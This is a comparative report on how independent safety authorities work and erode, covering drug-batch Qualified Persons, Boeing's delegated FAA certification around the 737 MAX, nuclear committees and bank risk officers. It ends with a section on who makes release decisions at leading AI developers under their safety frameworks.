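| Company support | Must enable her to do her job, for example with the necessary facilities | Gives the necessary resources as the example, and adds access to outlying sites and their electronic systems |
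| Suspension | Member states may allow it | Member states may allow it, and it applies to every manufacturing licence concerned |

The rule on suspension matters most for contract QPs, since a suspension over one client's products could make them lose work for other clients. British QPs already had a professional duty to decline products they did not know well enough, and the rule on experience turns that duty into law.

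The larger change concerns medicines that a company finishes close to the patient. Some cell therapies, for example, keep for only a few hours, so a hospital may have to do the last manufacturing steps. Under the February text, a central factory may register such places as decentralised sites, and its QP must supervise them. She has to audit them regularly, visit them in person from time to time, and confirm in writing that they follow good manufacturing practice. Spending two days a year at each of 40 hospitals would take her 80 working days. The text therefore requires the central factory to have QP resources in proportion to the number of sites and how much they do, and to prove this when it registers a site.

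If anything happens at a decentralised site that affects the quality or safety of a medicine, both the QP and the company that holds the marketing authorisation must also inform the regulators without undue delay. Reporting would be part of the QP's job, so she would not need to ask her employer first. The February text does not give her this duty for medicines made entirely at an ordinary factory.

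## Boeing's delegated certification authority before and after the 737 MAX crashes

An American aircraft maker cannot sell a new design until the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certifies that it meets safety standards. At Boeing, the company's own employees do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf. They have release power, because a design needs either their approval or the FAA's. Like the Qualified Person at a drug company, they owe a duty to the public while working for the business that wants the approval. The FAA used to choose and supervise these employees individually, but by the time it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, Boeing did both. By then, several Boeing employees knew of problems with software that later contributed to two crashes, but had not told the FAA.

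### Why the FAA uses company employees

Before the FAA certifies an aircraft design, the manufacturer has to show that it complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Congress first let aviation regulators delegate such findings in the 1920s, and regulators in other countries also delegate them. One reason to delegate is that the FAA would struggle to hire enough people who understand a new flight control system as well as its designers do. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote this report after an 18-month investigation.

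The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work, or roughly 60 for each FAA engineer. If those employees spent a fifth of their time on certification, the FAA would have needed another 300 engineers to replace them.

Defenders of the system could also cite its safety record, since American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The FAA's acting head was still citing this record in May 2019, two months after the second 737 MAX crash. But the record excluded both crashes because they involved foreign airlines, and many aircraft flying in those years were older designs that the FAA had certified under earlier arrangements.

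The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and have its own engineers review novel or safety-critical features. That division is sensible, but it depends on the FAA knowing which features are novel, and the FAA learns much of that from the manufacturer.

### From FAA appointees to a Boeing unit

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to make findings on its behalf. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants. Each engineer could consult an FAA contact, who oversaw the work. A former Boeing safety engineer who worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would.

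In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it delegates work to companies instead of individuals. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. It then selected the employees who would act for the FAA, with little FAA involvement, and managed them as a unit. These employees were called authorised representatives during the certification of the 737 MAX and are now called unit members.

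The FAA wanted fewer routine questions from individual engineers, so Boeing managers and advisers began to filter what reached it. Representatives could contact the FAA office directly only on narrow technical points about documented ways of meeting a rule. This saved the FAA time, but a worried representative normally had to persuade a Boeing colleague before the FAA heard about the concern.

| | Individual appointees | Boeing's ODA from 2009 | After the 2020 reform law |
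|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | By the FAA | By Boeing, with little FAA involvement | By Boeing, with FAA approval |
| Supervision of certification work | An FAA contact | Boeing managers, with the FAA overseeing the unit | Boeing managers, with FAA advisers |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular and direct | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers | Neither Boeing nor the FAA may forbid it |
| Pay | From an employer or clients | From Boeing | From Boeing |

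The table may make the older system look better than it was. Appointees at Boeing also depended on the company for pay and promotion, and the FAA seldom removed anyone. In one case it became concerned about an engineer's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until January 2001. Still, the FAA chose its appointees and talked to them regularly, and it gave up much of that control and contact under the ODA.

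FAA rules required Boeing to give the employees who represented the agency enough authority, and to protect them from interference and conflicting duties. Before it certified the 737 MAX, the FAA had reason to doubt that these protections were working. Its investigators had found that Boeing employees who should have represented the agency had represented the company instead. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 covered this and other violations. Boeing paid $12 million, and the two most senior people in its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the unit that did certification work for the FAA, had to stop advocating for the company.

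Unions representing FAA staff warned the agency in February 2017, a month before it certified the 737 MAX, that it was relying too heavily on later audits. They argued that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with a large financial stake to always make the right finding. They also doubted that spot checks months or years later would catch an unsafe feature before many aircraft had it.

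### What happened to MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines to compete with a new Airbus, and had to mount them further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. In some manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up too far, which can make the wings lose lift. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

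Boeing had evidence of the danger in 2012, when one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator test and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several authorised representatives knew of the test result between 2015 and 2018 and that none told the FAA, although no rule specifically required them to.

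In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They worried that emphasising that it was new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's main selling points was that pilots of the previous 737 would need little extra training. The group decided, and an authorised representative agreed, to use the name MCAS internally but present it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabiliser.

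Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had named the system to regulators many times and expressly called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS and that it was technically part of speed trim, but complained that Boeing had played it down. The minutes of the 2013 meeting support that complaint, because they say the wording was chosen to avoid extra scrutiny. The representative, whose job was to judge the design as the FAA would, approved wording meant to draw less of the FAA's attention to it.

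Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 so that it could move the stabiliser further and activate in more situations. Hours after the programme's leaders approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA office responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual. The office agreed without knowing about the redesign. FAA test pilots knew about it from taking part in the flight tests, but they did not tell their colleagues. Boeing did not update the certification plans, so the FAA office overseeing the company learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

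In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, an authorised representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Boeing reviewed the question, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The representative did not raise the matter with the FAA. Someone also asked what would happen if the software received false data from a sensor, and colleagues dismissed the concern.

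Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 (about a third) to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. It originally kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, but later delegated these to Boeing too. An international panel that reviewed the certification thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded a separate technical paper on MCAS if they had fully understood it. Writing that paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

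It is unclear whether a call from one representative would have been enough, since the FAA's own test pilots knew about the redesign and that did not lead to a new review. But the representatives had access to the ten-second simulator result and the question about repeated activation, which the agency's engineers lacked. A duty to report unresolved safety concerns would have brought both to the FAA's attention, whether or not the design broke a rule.

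### The alert that did not work

A second case involved less technical judgement. The 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack disagree alert, which should appear when its two sensors' readings differ by more than ten degrees for more than ten seconds. In 2015 a supplier fixed a software fault in a way that made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Fewer than 20% of the 737 MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had this display. Boeing tested and accepted the fix without noticing the side effect.

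Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the repair could wait until 2020, when it planned a software update for a new version of the aircraft. An authorised representative agreed. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and did not tell the FAA. By the time of the first crash, in October 2018, about 200 aircraft had alerts that did not work. Two months earlier, Boeing had given Lion Air, the airline involved, a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

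Boeing argued that the alert only gave pilots supplementary information and had no emergency procedure. An FAA review board agreed in February 2019 that its absence was not unsafe. This may be correct for the pilots, though Indonesian investigators thought a working alert would have helped the Lion Air crew understand their situation. It could also have led mechanics to the faulty sensor before the fatal flight.

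But the representative did not need to settle that argument, because the alert was part of the design the FAA had approved and so had to work on every aircraft Boeing delivered, as the agency's acting head confirmed in 2019. Checking that aircraft match their approved design is a basic part of certification. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that the company had "made a mistake". As of September 2020, the committee knew of no FAA penalty for the mistake.

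### Evidence of pressure

In November 2016, at the height of certification work on the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA about undue pressure. More than 520 replied. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Had perceived potential undue pressure | 39% of respondents |
| Had met it in more than one situation | 80% of that 39% |
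| Worried about the consequences of reporting it | 29% |
| Understood how to report it | 97% |

These figures imply that around 200 people had felt some pressure, about 160 of them more than once. In comments, they blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert. The survey measured perceptions, and "potential" undue pressure is a broad category, so the results do not establish that anyone approved something unsafe. Two-thirds of the unit may also not have answered. Even so, Boeing has promised to protect these employees from interference, and it should be alarmed that two in five respondents reported it.

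Boeing's leaders were less worried. Muilenburg pointed to the 97% who knew how to report pressure, and told the committee that competition "never takes priority over safety". John Hamilton, a chief engineer, said that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat representatives and that FAA auditors had agreed with its response. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. But more than a quarter of respondents were afraid to report pressure, which shows that, as with stop-work authority, people can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it.

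The FAA opened a formal case against Boeing over undue pressure in November 2018, rejected the company's response, and began two more investigations in 2019 and 2020.

Fear explains only part of what went wrong with MCAS. Representatives raised concerns with colleagues, who explained them away. Others apparently saw their job as checking compliance with specific rules, and a pilot's slow reaction in a simulator did not clearly break one.

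### When the FAA overruled its own experts

Returning certification work to the FAA may not be enough, because the agency's own engineers also had trouble prevailing over Boeing. They objected that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable to the 737 MAX's rudder. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, recommended against accepting Boeing's design, but their managers accepted it.

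The FAA resolved a dispute over the 787 Dreamliner more quickly. Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the wing, where it helped prevent lightning from igniting fuel, and built about 40 sets of wings before the FAA approved the change. FAA engineers rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with building the wings first, since Boeing bore the financial risk if the agency rejected the change. An FAA official involved thought Boeing was gambling that managers would not make it scrap so many wings.

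In a survey of the FAA's safety employees that finished in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the employees replied, so dissatisfied staff may have been overrepresented. FAA managers have the right to overrule their staff, and a specialist can be wrong, but a stronger role for the FAA would help only if its managers were willing to support their own engineers against the manufacturer.

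### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which also led to the 2024 rule on manufacturers' safety management systems. The act kept delegation but restored some of the FAA's control over who acts on the agency's behalf. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each person a manufacturer newly selects to make design findings for the agency. Boeing still proposes the candidates, so the FAA can reject someone unqualified but cannot choose someone more independent whom Boeing has not proposed.

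Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid a unit member to communicate with FAA staff. The FAA must also assign its own experts to advise unit members and monitor their performance. These rules restore much of what the older system offered. A representative with a question like the one about repeated MCAS activation would no longer need Boeing's permission to ask the FAA, though she would still have to decide to ask.

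The law also makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large passenger aircraft to interfere with a unit member's certification work. Interference includes threats, harassment and assigning duties that conflict with that work. Boeing already had to prevent interference as a condition of its ODA, but individual supervisors can now be fined, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. A poor pay rise is harder to punish than a threat, because a manager can usually give another reason for it.

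Two other provisions respond directly to MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how people will respond to a critical design feature before it delegates findings about that feature. This second rule would have required the FAA to examine the assumption about pilots' reaction times before delegating the MCAS work to Boeing.

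### What the expert panel found in 2024

Congress also ordered an independent review of companies with this kind of authority over large passenger aircraft, which in practice meant Boeing. The review panel began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. It conducted over 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour, with FAA staff and with people ranging from production workers to a Boeing director.

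The inquiry was broad but mostly qualitative, and the report does not include the number of interviewees who described each problem. Some Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Confidentiality agreements also kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report.

By then Boeing had separated the management of its ODA from its design engineers and business units, in 2021, and appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members, in 2022. The panel concluded that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and furlough ranking (the order in which the company sends employees home when it cuts staff), and could do so months after a refusal without mentioning it.

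The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Several findings describe how the old management kept its influence. Some engineers in the unit rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the previous ones. A company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of her certification work. Some unit members said managers treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns about interference. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms worked, but the company did not provide any.

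Employees also doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's online system for reporting safety concerns, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. Telling a manager can be quicker, but the manager who investigated a complaint might also control the pay of the employee who made it. Experienced staff were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA office that oversaw it, so the shortage of expertise that justified delegation also made delegation harder to supervise.

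The panel also criticised the FAA. Interviewees described cases where FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the agency's own oversight team, without consulting either. The FAA could therefore overrule a unit member who had refused an approval on its behalf. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a dispute.

In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing's structure did not give unit members enough independence, and that FAA engineers struggled to do certification work while also overseeing the company. The office made 14 recommendations, including steps to focus oversight on the greatest risks, and the FAA accepted them all.

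### The door plug and the return of authority

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had removed the plug to repair nearby rivets and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. It blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA's supervision.

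In 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and are separate from design approval. FAA staff were therefore certifying each 737 MAX when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory in 2023. They did not find that the bolts were missing either, as by then an interior panel covered the place where they should have been. An independent inspector at the end of a production line can miss a fault that workers accidentally covered several steps earlier.

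After the accident, the FAA limited production to 38 of the jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. In October 2024 the Inspector General reported that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective, and made another 16 recommendations, which the FAA also accepted. A year later the FAA let Boeing increase production but told Fortune (2025) that its oversight of the factories would not change.

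Boeing kept its ODA throughout. The FAA renewed it for three years in May 2025, and in September began to return Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which the agency had also withdrawn for the 787 in 2022. The FAA (2025) announced that, from 29 September, it and Boeing would issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. This would free FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check that employees could report safety problems without fear. That is a good reason to delegate the final check, since the mistake with the door plug occurred during assembly.

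Over eight months in which Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks, inspectors found similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, so the FAA (2026) returned the authority in full for both models from 20 July 2026. The decision helps Boeing increase production and deliveries, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026).

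The comparison is better evidence than Boeing's assurances, but Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was watching and that the company's authority depended on the result. The comparison also concerned finished aircraft, which inspectors can check against an approved design. The representatives who dealt with MCAS were helping to decide whether the design itself was safe, and alternating weeks cannot show how a unit member would handle such a question when a new model is late. The FAA's next scheduled decision on Boeing's ODA is due by the end of May 2028.

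## What secured independence in the seven cases, and what weakened it

The seven arrangements give different powers to different people, but several weakened in similar ways. The table compares them under current rules. "Outsider" here means someone outside the organisation, normally the regulator.

| | Power held | Who appoints and dismisses | Who pays | Who may override | Does an outsider learn of an override? | Legal basis |
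|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work authority, US offshore | Stop | Everyone on site holds it; employers hire and dismiss them | Employer | The person with ultimate work authority, who can order a restart | No duty to report | Federal regulation |
| Nuclear safety committees | Advisory | Company; in Britain the regulator can object to members | Company | The managers they advise | Yes in Britain, no duty in the US | Site licence in Britain; mostly company programmes accepted by the NRC in the US |
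| NASA's technical authorities | Control of standards and waivers; advisory on launches | NASA's leadership | NASA, but not the programme under review | The administrator | No duty to report | NASA's own rules |
| Bank chief risk officers | Advisory, with a say over limits | Bank; dismissal often needs board consent | Bank | Chief executive or board | Usually only the board does | Law, regulation or guidelines, depending on the country |
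| Aviation's accountable managers | Control of money and operations | Company; in the EU a change needs the authority's approval | Company | Nobody on the safety side; this manager can override the safety manager | No duty to report | National or EU rules based on ICAO standards |
| Qualified Persons | Release | Company, from people with the legal qualifications | Company or client | Nobody | No override exists | EU directive and national law |
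| Boeing's unit members | Release, on the FAA's behalf | Boeing, with FAA approval of new members who make design findings | Boeing | FAA managers | Yes, because the FAA makes it | Federal law and FAA rules |

The first row would be different for Norway. Employees there elect their safety representative, according to *Chapter 6. Safety representatives*, the text of the law from the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority (Arbeidstilsynet). If the representative halts dangerous work, the Authority decides whether the work may continue.

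### Everyone, a committee, a specialist or the boss

Giving everyone the power to stop work helps when anyone on site can see the danger. It helps much less when a worker would first have to win a technical argument, as the Deepwater Horizon disaster showed.

A committee is better placed to win that argument because it combines several kinds of expertise and has time to read. But it can discuss only what reaches its agenda, and the acid at Davis-Besse did not. One American plant's 1987 specifications, on file at the NRC, gave the onsite committee a list of procedures to review, plus any others that the plant superintendent decided affected nuclear safety. The manager of the plant under review therefore decided part of what the committee saw.

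A specialist who must sign off, such as a Qualified Person, is good at applying a known standard but not at finding a new hazard. Boeing's representatives were a weak check when they had to judge a new design with help from the colleagues who had designed it. NASA's engineers control the standards, so a programme cannot quietly loosen its own rules, but it needs no waiver for a hazard that no rule covers.

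An accountable manager can deal with problems that need money, such as a pilot shortage or an ageing part. The role works poorly for hazards that subordinates don't report, and for cost cuts that will cause an accident only after the manager has left. A chief risk officer can add up exposures that look harmless to each trading desk, but someone else usually decides whether the bank should reduce the total.

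These arrangements miss different hazards, so a company might sensibly use several at once. The benefit could be smaller than it looks if each group becomes less careful because another is also checking. Kim Pernell, who studied the rise of chief risk officers, suggests in an American Sociological Association press release that appointing one may have encouraged other bank managers to be less careful about risk.

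### What outsiders could enforce

Regulators could most easily enforce the safeguards they could check through a document, a signature or a vacant post. An inspector can look up who certified a batch of tablets or see that a bank has no chief risk officer. ONR can compare a British committee's minutes with what the operator did next.

Federal rules in eCFR require American offshore operators to have an accredited outside firm audit their safety management systems every three years. The audit team's leader must not be affiliated with the operator, although other members may be its employees. The operator must send BSEE the findings within 60 days, with a plan to correct any deficiencies. BSEE can fine an operator whose system falls short or start proceedings to disqualify it from operating offshore.

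The stop-work rules require records of training, safety reviews and decisions to resume work. Those records can show that a contractor learned about her right to stop a job and that someone decided to restart work after a stop, but not that she was passed over for the next job. For protection against that, she depends mostly on her employer's goodwill, as do the Boeing engineer whose manager decides her pay rise and the airline safety manager who hopes to be invited to the relevant meeting.

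In every case in the table, the organisation pays the people who may object to its plans. Only NASA prevents the managers under review from controlling that funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a stricter NASA arrangement for software whose failure could kill astronauts, in which the checking team has its own managers and budget. Because nobody in the seven cases is paid by an outsider, the cases cannot show how much difference outside pay would make.

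Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. They were also more likely to keep it if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Air pollution is easier to measure than the risk of a rare disaster, so these results may not carry over exactly to AI developers. If they do, a voluntary safety authority will be least effective at the companies that most need one.

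### Law, dismissal or notice

An arrangement is robust if it still constrains line management when delay is expensive and the last accident was long ago. The Qualified Person and the British nuclear committee look robust, since their rules have remained binding for years and managers cannot quietly set them aside. The American nuclear committees look fragile, as do Boeing's representatives before the 2020 reform and risk officers with no more protection than Lehman's had. The other arrangements fall in between.

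Legal backing does not separate the two groups well. All the arrangements except NASA's have some basis in law or in a regulator's rules, and Boeing's representatives were acting for a federal agency when one of them agreed to play down MCAS. What the law makes impossible matters more. Silicon Valley Bank broke a rule by having no chief risk officer but could keep operating, whereas a drug company with no Qualified Person cannot release anything for sale.

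Control of dismissal is an even worse guide to independence. A drug company can dismiss its Qualified Person without anyone's consent, yet she has the strongest power in the table. NASA's chief engineer and safety chief both worked for the administrator who wanted to launch Discovery, and both voted against the launch. Protection from dismissal matters most to people who can only advise, because their influence ends when they leave. A Qualified Person needs it less, because a batch she has refused to certify remains uncertified after she is dismissed.

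A duty to tell an outsider when safety advice is overridden explains independence better, though two cases don't fit. This duty is the clearest difference between the British nuclear committee and its American counterparts, which also have only advisory power. The first exception is the Qualified Person, whom nobody can override. The second is Discovery, where NASA had no duty to tell an outsider about the dispute, but the administrator still had to defend his decision in public. There is also little evidence about what the British rule has prevented, so its good reputation rests more on its design than on its results.

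A broader test of independence would be whether line management can settle a dispute by itself without any outsider knowing. It can in most of the weaker arrangements, but not when the dispute is with a Qualified Person, a British nuclear committee or a Norwegian safety representative.

Boeing is the main exception. Its managers had no formal right to override a representative who refused an approval, but this did not help, because the representatives who knew about the problems with MCAS accepted their colleagues' explanations. The test is partly circular, since an arrangement that managers cannot override is bound to look robust against overrides. It also does not measure whether anyone notices the hazard. For example, Qualified Persons certified contaminated valsartan for about six years without a manager overriding any of them.

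With those reservations, the safeguards rank roughly as follows, starting with the strongest:

1. The law forbids the company to proceed without the safety authority's approval, and the company cannot change the standard for giving it.
2. An outside body decides the dispute, or must hear about an override in time to act.
3. The company cannot dismiss the holder without consent from its board or a regulator.
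4. The managers under review do not control the safety authority's budget.
5. The holder reports directly to the board.
6. A written policy promises that nobody will suffer for objecting.

The order of this list is more certain at the top and bottom than in the middle. The most striking figures in favour of reporting to the board come from only 13 banks. Budgets could arguably rank above protection from dismissal, since Columbia's safety staff kept their jobs but could not afford their own analysis. The first safeguard also needs a standard to judge against, so for a new kind of hazard, telling an outsider about the disagreement will probably do more good.

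### How authority drained away

Reorganisations moved several safety authorities closer to line management. The FAA let Boeing choose and supervise its own representatives, NASA gave field centre directors a place in the chain of technical authority, and some nuclear operators divided the work of their independent engineers among other departments. These changes all had practical reasons, such as saving time or spreading the work over more people, and the loss of independence was easy to accept because it was a side effect.

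Long periods without accidents made requirements look unnecessary. A rule that prevents a rare accident and a rule that does nothing will usually have the same record for years, so anyone who wants to relax a rule can point to the lack of accidents. The American rules on nuclear committees loosened in steps over about two decades, and each step was defensible. Seventeen years after Lehman collapsed, bank regulators proposed to exempt most banks from the heightened standards. Some of these requirements probably did waste experts' time, but the absence of accidents isn't enough to tell which ones.

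Silicon Valley Bank went eight months without a chief risk officer. It may have tolerated the vacancy because it saved a salary and removed a potential objector. Oversight can also weaken when posts are filled but the people in them lack expertise. Lehman replaced its chief risk officer with an executive who knew less about risk, and experienced people left both Boeing's certification unit and the FAA office that supervised it.

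In other cases, objections were recorded but not acted on. Credit Suisse's limits flagged its exposure to Archegos, and its supervisor recorded hundreds of points for action, but there was no set consequence for failing to act by a certain date. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a subtler failure, in which a company records a challenge only after making the decision. The file then shows dissent that came too late to change anything.

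Perhaps the most common way people weakened independence was by reclassifying a problem, often sincerely, so that it never reached a safety authority that could object. They treated foam as a maintenance issue and acid as a cleaning job. Boeing presented new software as an addition to an old system, and Silicon Valley Bank reduced its measured risk by changing an assumption. A safety authority can keep all its formal powers while this happens, which is why the Columbia investigators wanted an independent body to decide what counted as an anomaly.

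### Form without practice

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a structure to gain legitimacy but carries on as before. The organisation then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between its structure and its work. Outsiders may go along with this, since trusting a committee is easier than testing it. Decoupling doesn't require cynicism, and the committee's members may believe in the committee.

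The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had these in place, which allows an unusually good test of whether they reduce risk. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared those banks with the ones that had to create a post or committee because of the law. If the new structures worked, risk should have fallen more at the second group.

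The risk oversight structures introduced under the Dodd-Frank Act did not consistently reduce risk at banks. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports 120 variations of an analysis using data up to 2018, some of which compared banks just above and below the law's size thresholds. The analysis measured risk in five ways, including swings in share prices and bad loans. The new structures were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the variations and significantly higher risk in 14%, with no significant effect in the other 83%. The threshold comparison could not be run for chief risk officers because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

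The finding by Balasubramanyan and colleagues is good evidence that creating the post of chief risk officer is not enough, but weaker evidence about independence. They counted anyone with "risk" in an executive title as a chief risk officer, and they could not tell from public filings whether that person actually reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Powerful and powerless officers therefore looked the same in the data. Ellul and Yerramilli found that stronger risk management was associated with lower risk, but they defined the post so broadly that every company in their sample had one by 2008. Their result must therefore come from differences in the strength of risk management, not from the existence of the post. The two findings are compatible if a chief risk officer reduces risk only when the bank gives the job some power.

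A safety authority can also have influence and use it for a goal other than safety. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) notes that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, and that the banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives then soared. It argues that risk experts favoured derivatives as a way to get the best return for the risk taken. According to Pernell, they used derivatives to bring risk up to the edge of what the rules allowed and saw a wider margin as a waste of shareholders' money. Rules on dismissal or reporting lines would not have prevented this, because these officers had adopted much the same goal as the business side rather than giving in to it.

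### How much seven cases can prove

Most of the reforms followed disasters, which makes them look more effective than they may be. Suppose an industry has a 2% chance of a major accident each year, and after one occurs it adopts a reform that does nothing. The industry still has an 82% chance of going ten years without another accident, and if it does, many people will credit the reform.

Attention also rises after a disaster, and regulators usually change several things at once. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2019) found strong evidence that bank risk fell after Dodd-Frank, but not because of the new posts and committees. A researcher who had looked only at the banks that created these posts and committees might well have credited them with the drop. Hardly any of the evidence from the other industries has a comparison group that could reveal such a mistake.

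Successful stops are hard to count because the accident never happens. Sometimes a veto's effect becomes visible only after the veto is removed. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the devil's advocate, a post the Catholic Church maintained for four centuries to argue against candidates for sainthood. The Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, and John Paul II canonised more saints than his predecessors of the previous five centuries combined. The change may not explain the increase, since a pope who wanted more saints might have found a way to canonise them even if the office had kept its power.

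The industries also differ in ways unrelated to independence. The Qualified Person's authority may have lasted partly because the decisions are easier than those NASA's engineers faced. A Qualified Person judges batches of a product the company has made many times against a written specification, while NASA's engineers had a few launches a year and no comparable test for falling foam.

Seven cases are too few to establish which safeguard made the difference, particularly when Boeing was included because it failed. If each case were described by six yes-or-no features and every answer were decided by a coin toss, the chance that at least one feature would correctly sort six or more of the seven cases into robust and fragile would be about one in three. The test of whether management can settle a dispute in private has the further disadvantage that it was chosen after the results were known.

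## How AI developers assign safety decisions, and proposals to strengthen them

The executives who run the leading AI developers usually also decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They make that decision under a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs based on what it can do. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, much as Lehman Brothers could raise its own risk limits.

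### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors.

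The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create (marginal risk). This gives them power over a release when a company is most tempted to go ahead because its rivals have. But the rule applies only if someone judges that the argument plays a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy.

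The same officer approves decisions about models, proposes changes to the policy and receives staff reports of possible breaches. Staff can report to another executive instead, and complaints about the officer must also reach a board member. The board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust, so the two executives cannot loosen it alone. The policy's governance section has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

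At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, or decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It rules out deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It gives oversight in the EU to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models there. A subsidiary's directors are usually in a weak position to stop a launch that the parent company wants, though this board may ask useful questions.

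The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before they allowed it to restructure. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), one concession requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. This unusual duty matters mainly when a dispute reaches the board.

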